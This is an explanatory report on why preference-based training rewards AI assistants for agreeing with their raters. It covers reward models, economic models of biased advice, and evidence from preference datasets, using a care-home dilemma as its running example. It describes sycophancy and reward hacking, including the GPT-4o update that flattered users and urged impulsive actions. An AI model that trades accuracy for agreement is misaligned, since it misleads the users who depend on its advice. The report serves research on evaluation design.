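# Evaluation designs that stop AI systems earning reward by agreeing with their raters

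## How agreement with a rater turns into reward

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model, a program that has learned to write from a very large amount of text. Before release, its developer trains it further on judgments of its answers, which come from people or AI models called raters. Raters hold opinions on many of the questions they see. If they favour answers that match those opinions, training makes such answers more common, whether or not the opinions are right. Researchers call the result sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with a person's views at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment.

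Several proposed changes to the rating process aim to remove this incentive, and how well they are likely to work depends on the kind of question. A rater's judgment of a weather forecast can be checked against the weather that follows, but no comparable event settles a moral question. People bring both personal and moral questions to AI assistants. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier.

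### From ratings to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has four steps.

1. Developers take a model that can already produce fluent text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one.
3. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many thousands of these choices. For any answer it outputs a single number, the reward, which is higher for answers that raters would probably prefer.
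4. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

In step 3 developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two rewards:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

If raters choose answer A in 60% of comparisons, the fitted difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. That number doesn't show why raters preferred A. They may have found it more accurate, or they may have already believed its conclusion.

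In step 4 developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant's answers drift from those of the starting model. A simpler procedure, best-of-N sampling, leaves the assistant unchanged. The assistant writes N answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A weaker penalty or a larger N pushes the answers harder towards high reward.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward as a lossy compression of what people want. Strong optimisation then finds answers that score well but serve the real aim badly. Researchers call this failure reward hacking, and the paper lists sycophancy among its common forms. Developers can replace the human raters with an AI judge, though the judge has its own blind spots. For mathematics and code, they can use a program that checks the final answer, but no such program exists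 for moral advice.

### The care-home question

Suppose a mother told her son, while she was well, that she would never move into a care home. She now lives alone, forgets her medication and has fallen twice. Her son could move her into one anyway, and he asks an AI assistant whether that would be permissible. A rater then compares two answers, one concluding that overriding her refusal would be wrong and the other that it would be permissible. Before reading either, the rater puts the probability that it would be wrong at 0.7. This probability is the rater's prior, which expresses their stance as a number.

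The question has a factual part and a moral part. The factual part covers how likely the mother is to fall again in her own house, how well a care home would protect her, and whether she would settle there or decline. The moral part is whether her consent outweighs her safety. A rater's prior of 0.7 can come from uncertainty about either part. One rater may be sure that only grave danger justifies overriding a refusal, and think there is a 30% chance that the danger is grave. Another may know the facts but be only 70% confident that her consent should outweigh her safety. Evidence about falls could settle the question for the first rater but would not change the second rater's prior.

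The example also shows the difference between the user, who asks the question, and the rater, who scores the answer. Discussions of sycophancy often conflate the two. If the son writes that he has probably decided to go ahead, an answer that approves agrees with the user but disagrees with the rater. Training can favour agreement with either, because a rater may reward an answer that matches their own belief or one that seems supportive of the user, even if they think the user is mistaken.

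How closely the rater's role matches the user's depends on who collects the ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared three public collections of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, users of an open website vote on answers to their own messages, so user and rater are the same person. In HH-RLHF, a collection from the AI company Anthropic, paid crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Community Alignment, a collection designed to study diverse values, annotators in five countries compare four answers at a time.

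A test that catches agreement with users can miss agreement with raters. Suppose the mother opens her own conversation with the assistant and asks whether her son may overrule her. If the assistant tells the son yes and the mother no, it has taken both sides of one dispute. *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for sycophancy in personal advice, counts this as moral sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats it as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because no consistent moral judgment supports both replies. But an assistant that has learned that raters usually condemn overriding a refusal will give mother and son the same answer. It will pass the consistency test even though its verdict reflects only the raters' stance.

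### Why a rater who wants the truth still favours agreement

Agreeing with raters can earn reward even when the raters are neither vain nor closed-minded. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) presents an economic model in which newspapers slant their reports towards readers' beliefs even though readers want only accurate information. The same argument applies to an adviser and a rater.

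A question has two possible answers, and the rater gives the more likely one a prior probability θ. Here that answer is "wrong to override", with θ = 0.7. The adviser is either high-quality or ordinary. A high-quality adviser always knows the right answer and reports it. An ordinary adviser receives a private signal that is correct with probability π, say 0.8, and may or may not report it honestly. The rater cannot see the adviser's type and, in the simplest version, never learns the right answer. The adviser knows its own type and wants the rater to think it is high-quality.

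Suppose at first that every adviser is honest. The rater expects a high-quality adviser to report "wrong" 70% of the time and an ordinary one to do so 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), because the ordinary adviser's errors bring its reports closer to an even split. A report of "wrong" is therefore mild evidence of quality. A rater who began by giving the adviser even odds of being high-quality would raise that probability to 53% after agreement and lower it to 44% after disagreement. This is correct reasoning from what the rater knows, since a person who thinks a claim is improbable has some reason to doubt a source that asserts it.

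An ordinary adviser whose indication points to "permissible" now gains by reporting "wrong". It cannot do so every time, though. If ordinary advisers never reported "permissible", only high-quality advisers would, and the unwelcome answer would become proof of quality. The process settles where neither report improves the adviser's standing, which requires ordinary advisers to report "wrong" exactly 70% of the time. With no feedback about the truth, the resulting bias is

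bias = (2θ − 1)(1 − π) / (θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π)

where bias means the probability that an ordinary adviser misreports an indication that contradicts the rater's prior. For an adviser with accuracy π = 0.8, the bias is 0.04/0.44, or 0.09, at θ = 0.6. At θ = 0.7 it is 0.08/0.38, or 0.21. A rater with no leaning, θ = 0.5, induces no bias at all. A better-informed adviser also shades less: with π = 0.9 and θ = 0.7 the figure drops to 0.12. The share of high-quality advisers drops out of the formula, so even a slight chance of meeting one is enough to create the incentive. (Without feedback the model allows several stable outcomes, and the formula describes the most informative of them.)

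The loss in accuracy is small on average, but it falls almost entirely on cases where the rater is mistaken. In the care-home case, the ordinary adviser's overall accuracy, judged from the rater's prior, falls from 80% to about 78%. If overriding is in fact permissible, the adviser says so only 63% of the time instead of 80%. If overriding is wrong, as the rater expects, shading its answers toward the rater's view raises its accuracy from 80% to 84%. A developer who checked the adviser only on questions where raters tend to be right would see accuracy improve.

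An experiment that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite helps explain why raters reward agreement. In Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), people judged studies of the death penalty's deterrent effect to be more convincing and better done when the results supported their own view. Psychologists often cite this as proof that people enjoy confirmation, but Gentzkow and Shapiro note that it fits equally well with people rationally judging a study's quality by whether its results match what they already believe. They also show that a source's bias toward its audience's beliefs shrinks when the truth may come out later or when a competing source can expose a false report.

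Training resembles this model only in part. The adviser in the model knows its own type, foresees what the rater will infer and chooses a report to protect its reputation. A language model needs no such plan, because the training algorithm raises the probability of whatever earned high reward. Even an assistant with no representation of the rater will drift towards agreement if agreeing answers score higher. In the economic model, readers know that ordinary advisers shade their reports and discount agreement accordingly, which is why the bias stops at 0.21. A reward model that developers fit once and leave fixed does not increase its discount as the assistant becomes more agreeable, so the reputation argument does not limit training to that figure. The amount of agreement that training produces depends on the reward and on how strongly the algorithm optimises for it.

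### How training amplifies a small preference

The central mathematical result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) is that training raises agreement when agreeing answers are more common among the starting model's high-reward answers than among all its answers.

They begin with the ideal solution to step 4 of RLHF. For a given request, the trained model produces each answer y with a probability proportional to

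(probability of y under the starting model) × exp(β × reward of y)

where β stands for optimisation pressure: the larger β is, the weaker the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Now let A equal 1 when an answer agrees with the stance in the request and 0 when it does not. The change in the rate of agreement is then

change = Cov(A, exp(β × reward)) / Z

where the covariance runs over answers from the starting model, and Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over those same answers. Since Z is always positive, the covariance alone decides the direction. If it is positive, agreement rises; if it is negative, agreement falls.

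Under weak optimisation, agreement rises when answers that agree with a stance earn a higher average reward than answers that do not. The difference between these two averages is the agreement gap.

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into near-uniform agreement by the model. Suppose half of the starting model's answers to the care-home question agree with a stance and half disagree, with no difference in quality. Suppose also that raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, so the reward model gives every agreeing answer an advantage of 0.41. The trained model then agrees 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. The effect is weaker if the starting model hardly ever agrees. From a rate of 1%, the same advantage at β = 5 raises agreement only to about 7%. The questions most exposed to this effect are those on which a model's answers already vary,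 which are likely to include contested moral questions.

The average gap doesn't always predict whether optimisation will raise agreement. Under strong optimisation the best-scoring answers count for most, so a few agreeing answers with very high reward can raise agreement even where the average gap is negative. The gap can also be negative when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons, and the remaining tenth are so bad that they lose 99% of theirs. Agreeing answers still win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is lower than that of the other answers because Bradley–Terry gives very low rewards to answers that almost always lose.

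Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in existing reward models. They took factual questions from standard test sets and added a user's mistaken belief, either as a tentative suggestion or as a challenge to the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As the theory predicts, increasing N in best-of-N sampling raised sycophancy on prompts with a positive gap and lowered it on prompts with a negative one.

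On most prompts, then, the reward models favoured correction, so a fixed "agreement is good" rule does not describe them. But these questions had known answers, so reward for accuracy could offset reward for agreement. The study defines sycophancy as agreement with a false stance, and that definition does not work for the care-home question because nobody can supply a list of false moral stances. The covariance result still applies, since it holds for any measurable feature of an answer, including agreement with a moral view that may be right. Training will amplify whichever verdict earns more reward, whether or not it deserves that reward.

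Collecting opinions from both sides of a dispute does not remove the gap either. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters can favour agreement with the son when he asks and with the mother when she asks. A dataset with equal numbers of each case would look balanced, but a reward model could still learn from it to score agreement higher.

### What human ratings reward

The best-known early evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF preference dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how each feature changed the chance that a human preferred an answer. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The effect was modest, since no feature shifted the probability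 by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances of being preferred.

In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote out 266 common misconceptions and asked crowdworkers to choose between an answer that corrected the user and a persuasive answer that agreed with the mistake. The crowdworkers had not voiced the misconceptions themselves and had no internet access. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. On the hardest ones, the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time, even against a correction that explained the error. Agreement can therefore still earn reward when the rater is not the user, if the rater cannot tell which answer is right.

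Sharma and colleagues also found that some forms of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced others. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must contribute too.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) later examined which kinds of agreement raters prefer in personal advice, using 1,404 requests from three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely than the rejected answers to accept the user's framing of the situation. Comforting the son about a hard decision differs from telling him that the decision is right, and only comfort showed a clear advantage in these data.

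*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which sycophantic advice raised participants' ratings of response quality by 0.38 points and their moral trust in the AI by 0.31. It also strengthened their belief that they were in the right by 1.08 points and lowered their stated likelihood of repairing the relationship by 0.53. The rise in moral trust is consistent with Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument, since people with no independent check would take agreement as a sign of a good adviser. But simple pleasure at being supported would produce the same numbers, so the ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right.

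The most detailed recent check, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, supports a more qualified conclusion. They used an AI grader to rate 41,783 interactions on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They then computed a margin for each dataset by taking the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival and subtracting the percentage in which it was less agreeable. Ties were the most common result in every dataset.

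| Dataset | All comparisons | Contested factual claims | Contested moral or interpersonal claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +9.8% | +14.7% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +7.8% | +19.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +1.1% | +3.3% | −2.3% |

The overall margins are small. Margins were also often positive where the user's claim was valid and agreement was the right response, with +14.5% for valid factual claims in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that people generally reward flattery and models learn it from them.

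The results are less reassuring for moral questions, because in all three datasets the margin was larger for contested moral and interpersonal claims than for contested factual ones. The care-home question belongs in the contested moral column. The largest figure in the table comes from Chatbot Arena, where people rate answers to their own messages. Marking a moral claim "invalid" is itself a moral judgment, so that column depends on the grader's moral outlook, unlike a column of factual errors. The study also measured agreement with the claim in the user's message, not with what the crowdworkers in HH-RLHF or Community Alignment themselves believed, so the rater's own stance is largely unmeasured.

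AI raters can introduce the same pressure through their instructions. In the same study, the researchers trained a small Meta model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge that scored answers against a rubric, a list of criteria. Each rubric either emphasised or suppressed one of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, which the researchers had picked because emphasising them seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement. After 1,000 training steps, the models inappropriately agreed with users in 39.9% of cases under the emphasising rubrics and 36.9% under the suppressing ones, a difference that had grown steadily during training. When the researchers picked 20 values at random instead, emphasising a value increased inappropriate agreement for some values and reduced it for others. The experiment is still useful because it deliberately changes the reward and observes how behaviour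 changes, which an audit of old ratings cannot do.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the product's main models. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

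OpenAI gave a partial explanation in terms of reward. Its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, harmless when tested one at a time, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company did not publish an experiment that isolated the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed remains uncertain.

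The review before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who appeared to like it, and its standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the other results were favourable. Users had supplied part of the reward and then part of the evidence that the reward had worked. A model trained on a set of preferences will tend to pass a check based on those same preferences, whatever behaviour they produced.

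### Where a design can intervene

A developer can correct the reward after the rating is given, for instance with the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues derive, or change the rating itself. The care-home case allows five changes to the rating. The developer can delay it until the mother has spent six months in the home or in her own house. The developer can also have the rater score only the reasoning about consent and risk, not the verdict. A third option is to choose a rater who has thought at length about such cases, or a group whose members disagree, because they may put less weight on a quick first reaction. Fourth, one AI system can argue for the mother's refusal and another for the son's intervention before the rater decides. Finally, the developer can hide which answer agrees with the son or matches the rater's own prior of 0.7, although the match with the rater's own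 view is very hard to hide when an answer states its conclusion.

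## When agreement is evidence of good moral judgment and when it is bias

Keeping raters' opinions out of their ratings would be the most direct way to stop them rewarding agreement, but it would also discard opinions that may be right. For example, a rater who has looked after an ageing parent and thinks it would probably be wrong to override the mother's refusal may know something that the assistant's answer leaves out.

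### What a rater's stance is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a rating can lose by ignoring the rater's stance. For now, treat the care-home question as having a right answer, and suppose the rater's prior of 0.7 is well founded: in 70% of cases that look like this one, overriding the refusal really is wrong. An assistant that reaches the right verdict in 60% of such cases tells the son that it would be permissible. The probability that it would be wrong is then

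(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28 / 0.46 = 0.61

The rater should still think the assistant is probably mistaken. Someone who ignored the prior would put the probability of a mistake at 0.4 and endorse the answer. For a better assistant that is right in 80% of cases, the same calculation gives 0.37, and the rater should change their mind.

The stance is also evidence about how reliable the assistant is, as it was for the adviser in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model. Suppose the rater thinks the assistant is equally likely to be good, with 90% of its verdicts right, or poor, with 50% right. A good assistant would answer "permissible" 34% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time, so hearing "permissible" should lower the rater's probability that the assistant is good from 50% to 40%.

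### Counting the same stance twice

The rater makes an error by using the stance to judge the assistant and then using it again to judge the question. In the example with good and poor assistants, the average accuracy is 70%, which equals the rater's confidence. The two cancel out, so an answer of "permissible" should leave the rater at exactly 50%. Suppose instead that the rater first marks the assistant down for disagreeing, which lowers its expected accuracy to 66%, and then combines this figure with the original prior. The result is 54% for "wrong", which is four points too high because the rater has counted one opinion twice.

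The error grows when many ratings depend on one belief. Suppose the assistant disagrees with the rater about ten care-home cases. If the rater's ten opinions were separate pieces of evidence, the probability that the assistant is good would fall to 2%. But all ten may follow from the rater's belief that consent outweighs safety, and the assistant's ten answers from the opposite belief. In that case, the ten ratings record a single disagreement, and the probability should stay at 40%. A reward model trained only on which answers won cannot distinguish these two situations.

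These figures also hold the rater's reliability fixed, although a disagreement shows only that one of the two is wrong. If the rater might also be good or poor, with the same odds and accuracies, then a disagreement considered by itself lowers each one's probability of being good to 40%.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2007) describes two friends who judge who won each of a long series of horse races but never learn the results. At first, each thinks the other is an equally good judge. Suppose one of them is 70% confident in her own verdict every time they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about 70 and would be almost certain that she was the better judge, without having seen any results. Elga calls this absurd. He argues for the "equal weight view", that people who regard each other as equally reliable on a question should,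 when they disagree, think each equally likely to be right.

A developer who counts an assistant's "moral errors" by asking raters where it went wrong is in the same position as Elga's race-goer. The error rate measures how often the assistant disagreed with its raters, so a better score after training shows only that it now disagrees with them less.

### The dispute over independence

David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), defends a principle he calls Independence, which would rule out counting the stance twice. Under Independence, someone deciding how much weight another person's belief deserves should set aside the reasoning that led to their own view of the disputed question. In his standard example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other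 gets $45. The first friend cannot reasonably argue that the other must have made a mistake because the answer is $43. She should become much less confident in her own figure.

Under Independence, a rater assessing the assistant on the care-home question can consider whether it read the son's message properly, stated the medical facts correctly and has done well on undisputed cases. Independence rules out the argument "consent comes first, this answer denies it, so this assistant reasons badly".

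The principle sometimes allows a person to stay confident despite disagreement. If the first friend had checked her sum repeatedly on paper and with a calculator, she could reasonably suspect something odd, such as that the other friend was joking or ill. Her suspicion would rest on the reliability of her method, which she could have explained before seeing the bill. Christensen adds that such cases have little bearing on controversial questions, because people almost never disagree about beliefs they can form so reliably.

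Repeated disagreement can also justify distrust, as Christensen shows with almanacs. Suppose nearly all almanacs are accurate, a few are hopeless, and a reader has good reason to trust her own. If another almanac contradicts hers once, she should lose much of her confidence on that point. If it contradicts hers on 17 unrelated facts, it is almost certainly one of the bad ones. A rater can draw the same conclusion about an assistant that gets many unrelated and uncontroversial moral questions wrong. Disagreement on ten care-home cases that all depend on consent does not support that conclusion, because the cases are related.

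Christensen points out that if you calculate your share of a restaurant bill as $43, learning that a reliable friend also got $43 gives you a reason to be more confident, but noticing that you got $43 yourself does not. Agreement from a sycophantic assistant is closer to noticing your own answer. Suppose a rater is 70% confident in a judgment. If an independent assistant with 80% accuracy agrees, the rater's confidence should rise to 90%. If the assistant would have agreed whatever the merits, the rater's confidence should stay at 70%.

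Independence is hardest to apply when people who disagree about one moral question also disagree about many related ones. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They have also argued about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so even after setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann expects Beth to get abortion wrong. She therefore does not regard Beth as a peer on that question and need not give Beth's view equal weight.

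The care-home question is related to others of this kind, such as whether a patient may refuse life-saving treatment, whether a promise to a parent still binds when circumstances change, and whether a family may restrict one member for her own good. On Elga's account, a rater who dislikes the assistant's answers to those questions may discount its answer to the care-home question. That may be reasonable for the rater, but it is a serious problem for training, because it rewards whichever assistant shares the rater's general outlook. Asking raters to pick colleagues whose judgment they respect would not help much because, as Elga observes, the people we count as peers on controversial questions tend to hold views similar to our own.

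Christensen thinks Ann has more to go on than this suggests. She knows that Beth is intelligent and honest and has heard the arguments. He accepts that as two people disagree about more things, they have less undisputed evidence for judging each other, and the pressure to revise their views gradually weakens. But he thinks this happens because they lack good reasons to be confident about either person's reliability. If he is right, a rater can sometimes stay at 0.7 about the mother and still have no grounds for calling the assistant a poor judge. Training depends on the rater's judgment of the assistant, because the reward depends on the mark and not on what the rater still believes about the mother.

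In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence on the question itself. In his example, two people study the same evidence. One puts the probability of a hypothesis at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, which is what the evidence supports. If they split the difference at 0.5, the person who reasoned well moves as far as the person who reasoned badly. The problem is worse when two people arrive at 0.7 and 0.9 but the evidence supports only 0.3. They settle on 0.8, which is supposedly reasonable, although neither person's original belief was.

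Rating would be pointless if Kelly were wholly wrong about this. Suppose the answer to the son treats his mother's forgotten medication as proof that she cannot decide where to live. This is a bad inference, because someone can forget tablets and still understand what moving would mean. The flaw bears directly on the disputed question, so a rater who had to ignore it could not assess the answer's reasoning.

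Christensen replies that responding correctly to a disagreement is only part of being reasonable. The person who misread the evidence is still at fault for that mistake, even after moving to 0.5. Christensen also agrees with Kelly that an onlooker who has the evidence and knows both opinions should end up somewhere below 0.5, because the evidence counts as well as the opinions. A rater who comes to two conflicting answers without a stance is such an onlooker, but a rater with a prior of 0.7 is a party to the dispute.

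Kelly concedes that someone who hasn't seen the evidence, and knows only that two equally well-informed people gave a claim probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, can reasonably settle on 0.5. A reward model fitted to raters' choices without their reasons is in much the same position, because it can't give more weight to the rater who spotted the bad inference than to the one who disliked the verdict.

The dispute remains open. In an abstract among his *Online Papers*, Kelly says there is good reason to reject Independence, while Christensen (2020), in *Formulating Independence*, concedes that existing versions of the principle tend to be vague or ambiguous. Kelly's position is hard for a developer to apply because it favours the person who in fact weighed the reasons correctly, and a rater who weighed them badly will usually feel just as sure. To tell the two apart, the developer needs some way to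 check who is right.

### Why moral advisers are hard to calibrate

Weather forecasters have such a check. Anyone can test whether a forecaster is well calibrated, without knowing any meteorology, by taking all the days on which she gave a 70% chance of rain and counting how many were wet. If about 70% were, her probabilities can be trusted.

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, argues that moral experts may exist but nobody is in a position to identify them. Sherman (2014) sets out her case in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*. People can know that there are experts on climate change without following the science, but for moral experts there is no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy". Long study does not supply one, because philosophers who have examined moral questions thoroughly have not converged on answers. A reputation for wisdom does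 not supply one either, because different traditions admire people who disagree with each other. McGrath also claims that on hotly contested questions we have as much reason to suspect error in ourselves as in those who disagree with us.

Hiring raters for their expertise in ethics doesn't solve the problem if Cholbi is right that the conditions for moral expertise depend on moral theory. To choose those experts, a developer must already have some view of what good ethics looks like.

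The philosopher Nathan King replies with the example of the abolitionists, who did not first have to prove that slavery was wrong to have good reason to think that money from the slave trade was distorting their opponents' judgment. McGrath accepts the point, having already granted that one can discount a view that rests entirely on fallacious arguments. But she asks whether there is any current controversy in which one side clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias. Sherman tentatively argues that supporters of same-sex marriage and of equality between the sexes can claim this kind of advantage over their opponents.

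Sherman also uses human cloning to show where treating everyone as equally reliable would lead. He is inclined to think nothing is inherently wrong with it, though he has doubts, while large majorities in a Gallup poll of Americans said it was wrong. If every respondent's judgment is as good as his, he should become highly confident that they are right. A reward model that averages over many raters relies on a similar assumption, and the assistant it trains would learn the majority's opinion.

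King's reply gives a developer some ways to check raters. If a rater's 0.7 reflects a guess about the danger of falls, the developer can test it against what happens to people like the mother, but no such test exists if the 0.7 reflects doubt about whether consent should prevail. The developer can still find out whether the doubtful rater works for a care-home company, believes something false about dementia or contradicts themselves from one case to the next. No independent check proves that financial interests distort moral views, but Sherman notes strong indirect support, since they distort other kinds of judgment. A conflict of interest, a false belief or a contradiction can disqualify a rater, but a rater with none of these may still be wrong about consent.

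### What "better" could mean

The calculations so far depend on the judgment "wrong to override" being either true or false. Philosophers disagree about whether such judgments can be true or false, and about what would make them so. The answers affect what a rating can measure.

Moral realists hold that there are moral truths independent of us. The abstract of a paper by Kelly and McGrath defines a minimal realist as someone who thinks a domain contains truths that are not in any interesting sense of our own making. On this view, the rater's 0.7 is an ordinary probability, and an assistant can be more or less accurate even if nobody ever finds out. Accuracy is the right aim, but a developer can approach it only indirectly, by removing known causes of error and looking for agreement among people who reasoned separately. Coherence alone isn't enough, since someone's moral beliefs can fit together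 and still depend on a mistaken one.

Another view is that moral truth is whatever people would endorse after suitable reflection. A rater who answers 0.7 is then, roughly, predicting that they, or some wider group, would judge the act wrong after learning the facts and thinking calmly, which the philosopher John Rawls called a considered judgment. This makes a kind of calibration possible, because a developer can collect people's first reactions, give them information and time, and see which reactions they keep. It is hard to decide whose reflection counts and under what conditions. If the mother and her son reflected equally well and still disagreed, someone who holds this view would have to decide whether one of them is mistaken or there is no single answer.

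The third possibility is that there is no moral truth beyond people's attitudes. Singh defines moral anti-realism as the denial that there are objective moral facts or objectively correct answers to moral questions, which also covers many who accept the reflective view. If there are only attitudes, the 0.7 may express how strongly the rater disapproves, and there is no moral fact to which Bayes' theorem could apply. A developer can still check whether an answer's facts are right, whether its advice is consistent, and whether that advice serves the values the son holds when he isn't exhausted and looking for permission. Sycophancy is still a fault on this view if the assistant misleads him about the facts, or supports what he wants on a bad evening against commitments he has had for years. But a rater could not mark an answer down for being morally mistaken, only for conflicting with some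 person's or group's values, and the developer would have to say whose.

### Three tests for a design

A developer rarely needs to decide which of these views is right before changing how ratings work. Three tests make sense under all of them, although "good judgment" means something somewhat different under each.

1. Does the design remove the reward for mere agreement? Write two equally careful answers to the son, one concluding that overriding the refusal would be wrong and the other that it would be permissible. Give both to raters who lean each way. If the design works, a rater's stance no longer predicts which answer wins. The answers must match in quality, because in ordinary data agreeing answers may score higher when the raters happen to be right.

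2. Does it keep the reward for good judgment? Take a sound answer and damage it: invent a figure for the risk of another fall, leave out the option of carers visiting the mother at home, or add the bad inference from her forgotten tablets. The damaged version should lose at least as often as it did under ordinary rating. Awarding rewards by tossing a coin would pass the first test and fail this one. So would penalising agreement so heavily that a well-argued answer lost whenever the rater already believed its conclusion.

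3. Does it avoid creating a new audience to please? An assistant that hospital ethicists rate can learn what hospital ethicists like to hear. The developer should find out whose opinions predict reward under the new design, and whether they still do so when answers match in quality. If moral truth is what suitable reflection would endorse, matching the conclusions of reflective people is part of the aim. The test is then whether the assistant still earns reward when those people, after more thought, reject a view they are known for.

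## Scoring answers after the outcome is known

A developer can wait for events to show which answer was right, then score answers against those events instead of a rater's opinion. Such later evidence is an outcome check if it is independent of the rater's stance. For example, six months after the son decides, he will know whether his mother has had another serious fall.

### How the chance of a check changes the best report

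When the truth never comes out, the ordinary adviser in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model misreports 21% of unwelcome indications, given a rater's prior of 0.7 and an adviser who is right 80% of the time. Gentzkow and Shapiro then suppose that the rater learns the truth with probability μ, after the adviser has reported. For an adviser whose evidence points to "permissible", the expected gain from reporting "wrong" instead is

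gain = (1 − μ) × (gain without feedback) + μ × (gain with feedback)

Without feedback, an adviser gains by agreeing against its own evidence, because agreement improves its reputation. With feedback, it loses by doing so, because a report that goes against its evidence is more likely to be wrong. A high-quality adviser never makes mistakes, so a single exposed error proves that the adviser is ordinary.

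Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that at or above a threshold, μ*, honest reporting is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which no adviser gains by changing its report. They give no figure for μ*. The following numbers were calculated for this report from their formulas. The calculations are based on the assumptions that the adviser is equally likely to be high-quality or ordinary, and that its payoff is the rater's final probability that it is high-quality.

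1. Without feedback, as in the earlier example, agreement leaves the adviser with a reputation of 0.530 and disagreement with 0.441, so the gain from agreeing is 0.089.
2. With feedback, a correct report gives a reputation of 1/(1 + 0.8), or 0.556, and an error gives zero. If the adviser had no leaning before it saw its evidence, it is now 80% sure of "permissible". Switching to "wrong" changes its expected reputation by (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.556, or −0.333.
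3. The two effects balance at μ* = 0.089 / (0.089 + 0.333), or about 0.21.

If the adviser starts from the rater's prior of 0.7, the same evidence leaves it only 63% sure of "permissible". Switching is then less likely to be exposed as an error, so the threshold rises to about 0.38. An adviser that shares the rater's prior therefore needs more frequent checks to stay honest.

Checking less often than the threshold rate still helps. When the truth becomes known one time in ten, an adviser that started with no leaning misreports about 12% of unwelcome indications, and one that shares the rater's prior misreports about 17%.

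As evidence, Gentzkow and Shapiro note that local sports columnists don't excessively favour their home teams when they forecast results, which readers can check within days. They expect more slant in coverage of foreign wars or tax policy, where the truth emerges slowly or not at all.

A similar calculation applies to training, although no reputation is at stake. Suppose an agreeing answer earns 0.41 more reward than a disagreeing one when nobody checks, which is the gap produced when raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. When somebody checks, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the unwelcome answer is right 80% of the time, training favours it only when μ, the chance of a check, is above about 0.4. If a right answer earns 5 instead, the threshold falls to about 0.12. A developer can compensate for rare checks by giving each one more weight. If μ is zero, no weight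 is large enough, because the assistant never receives the reward for being right.

### Why seeing the advice is not enough

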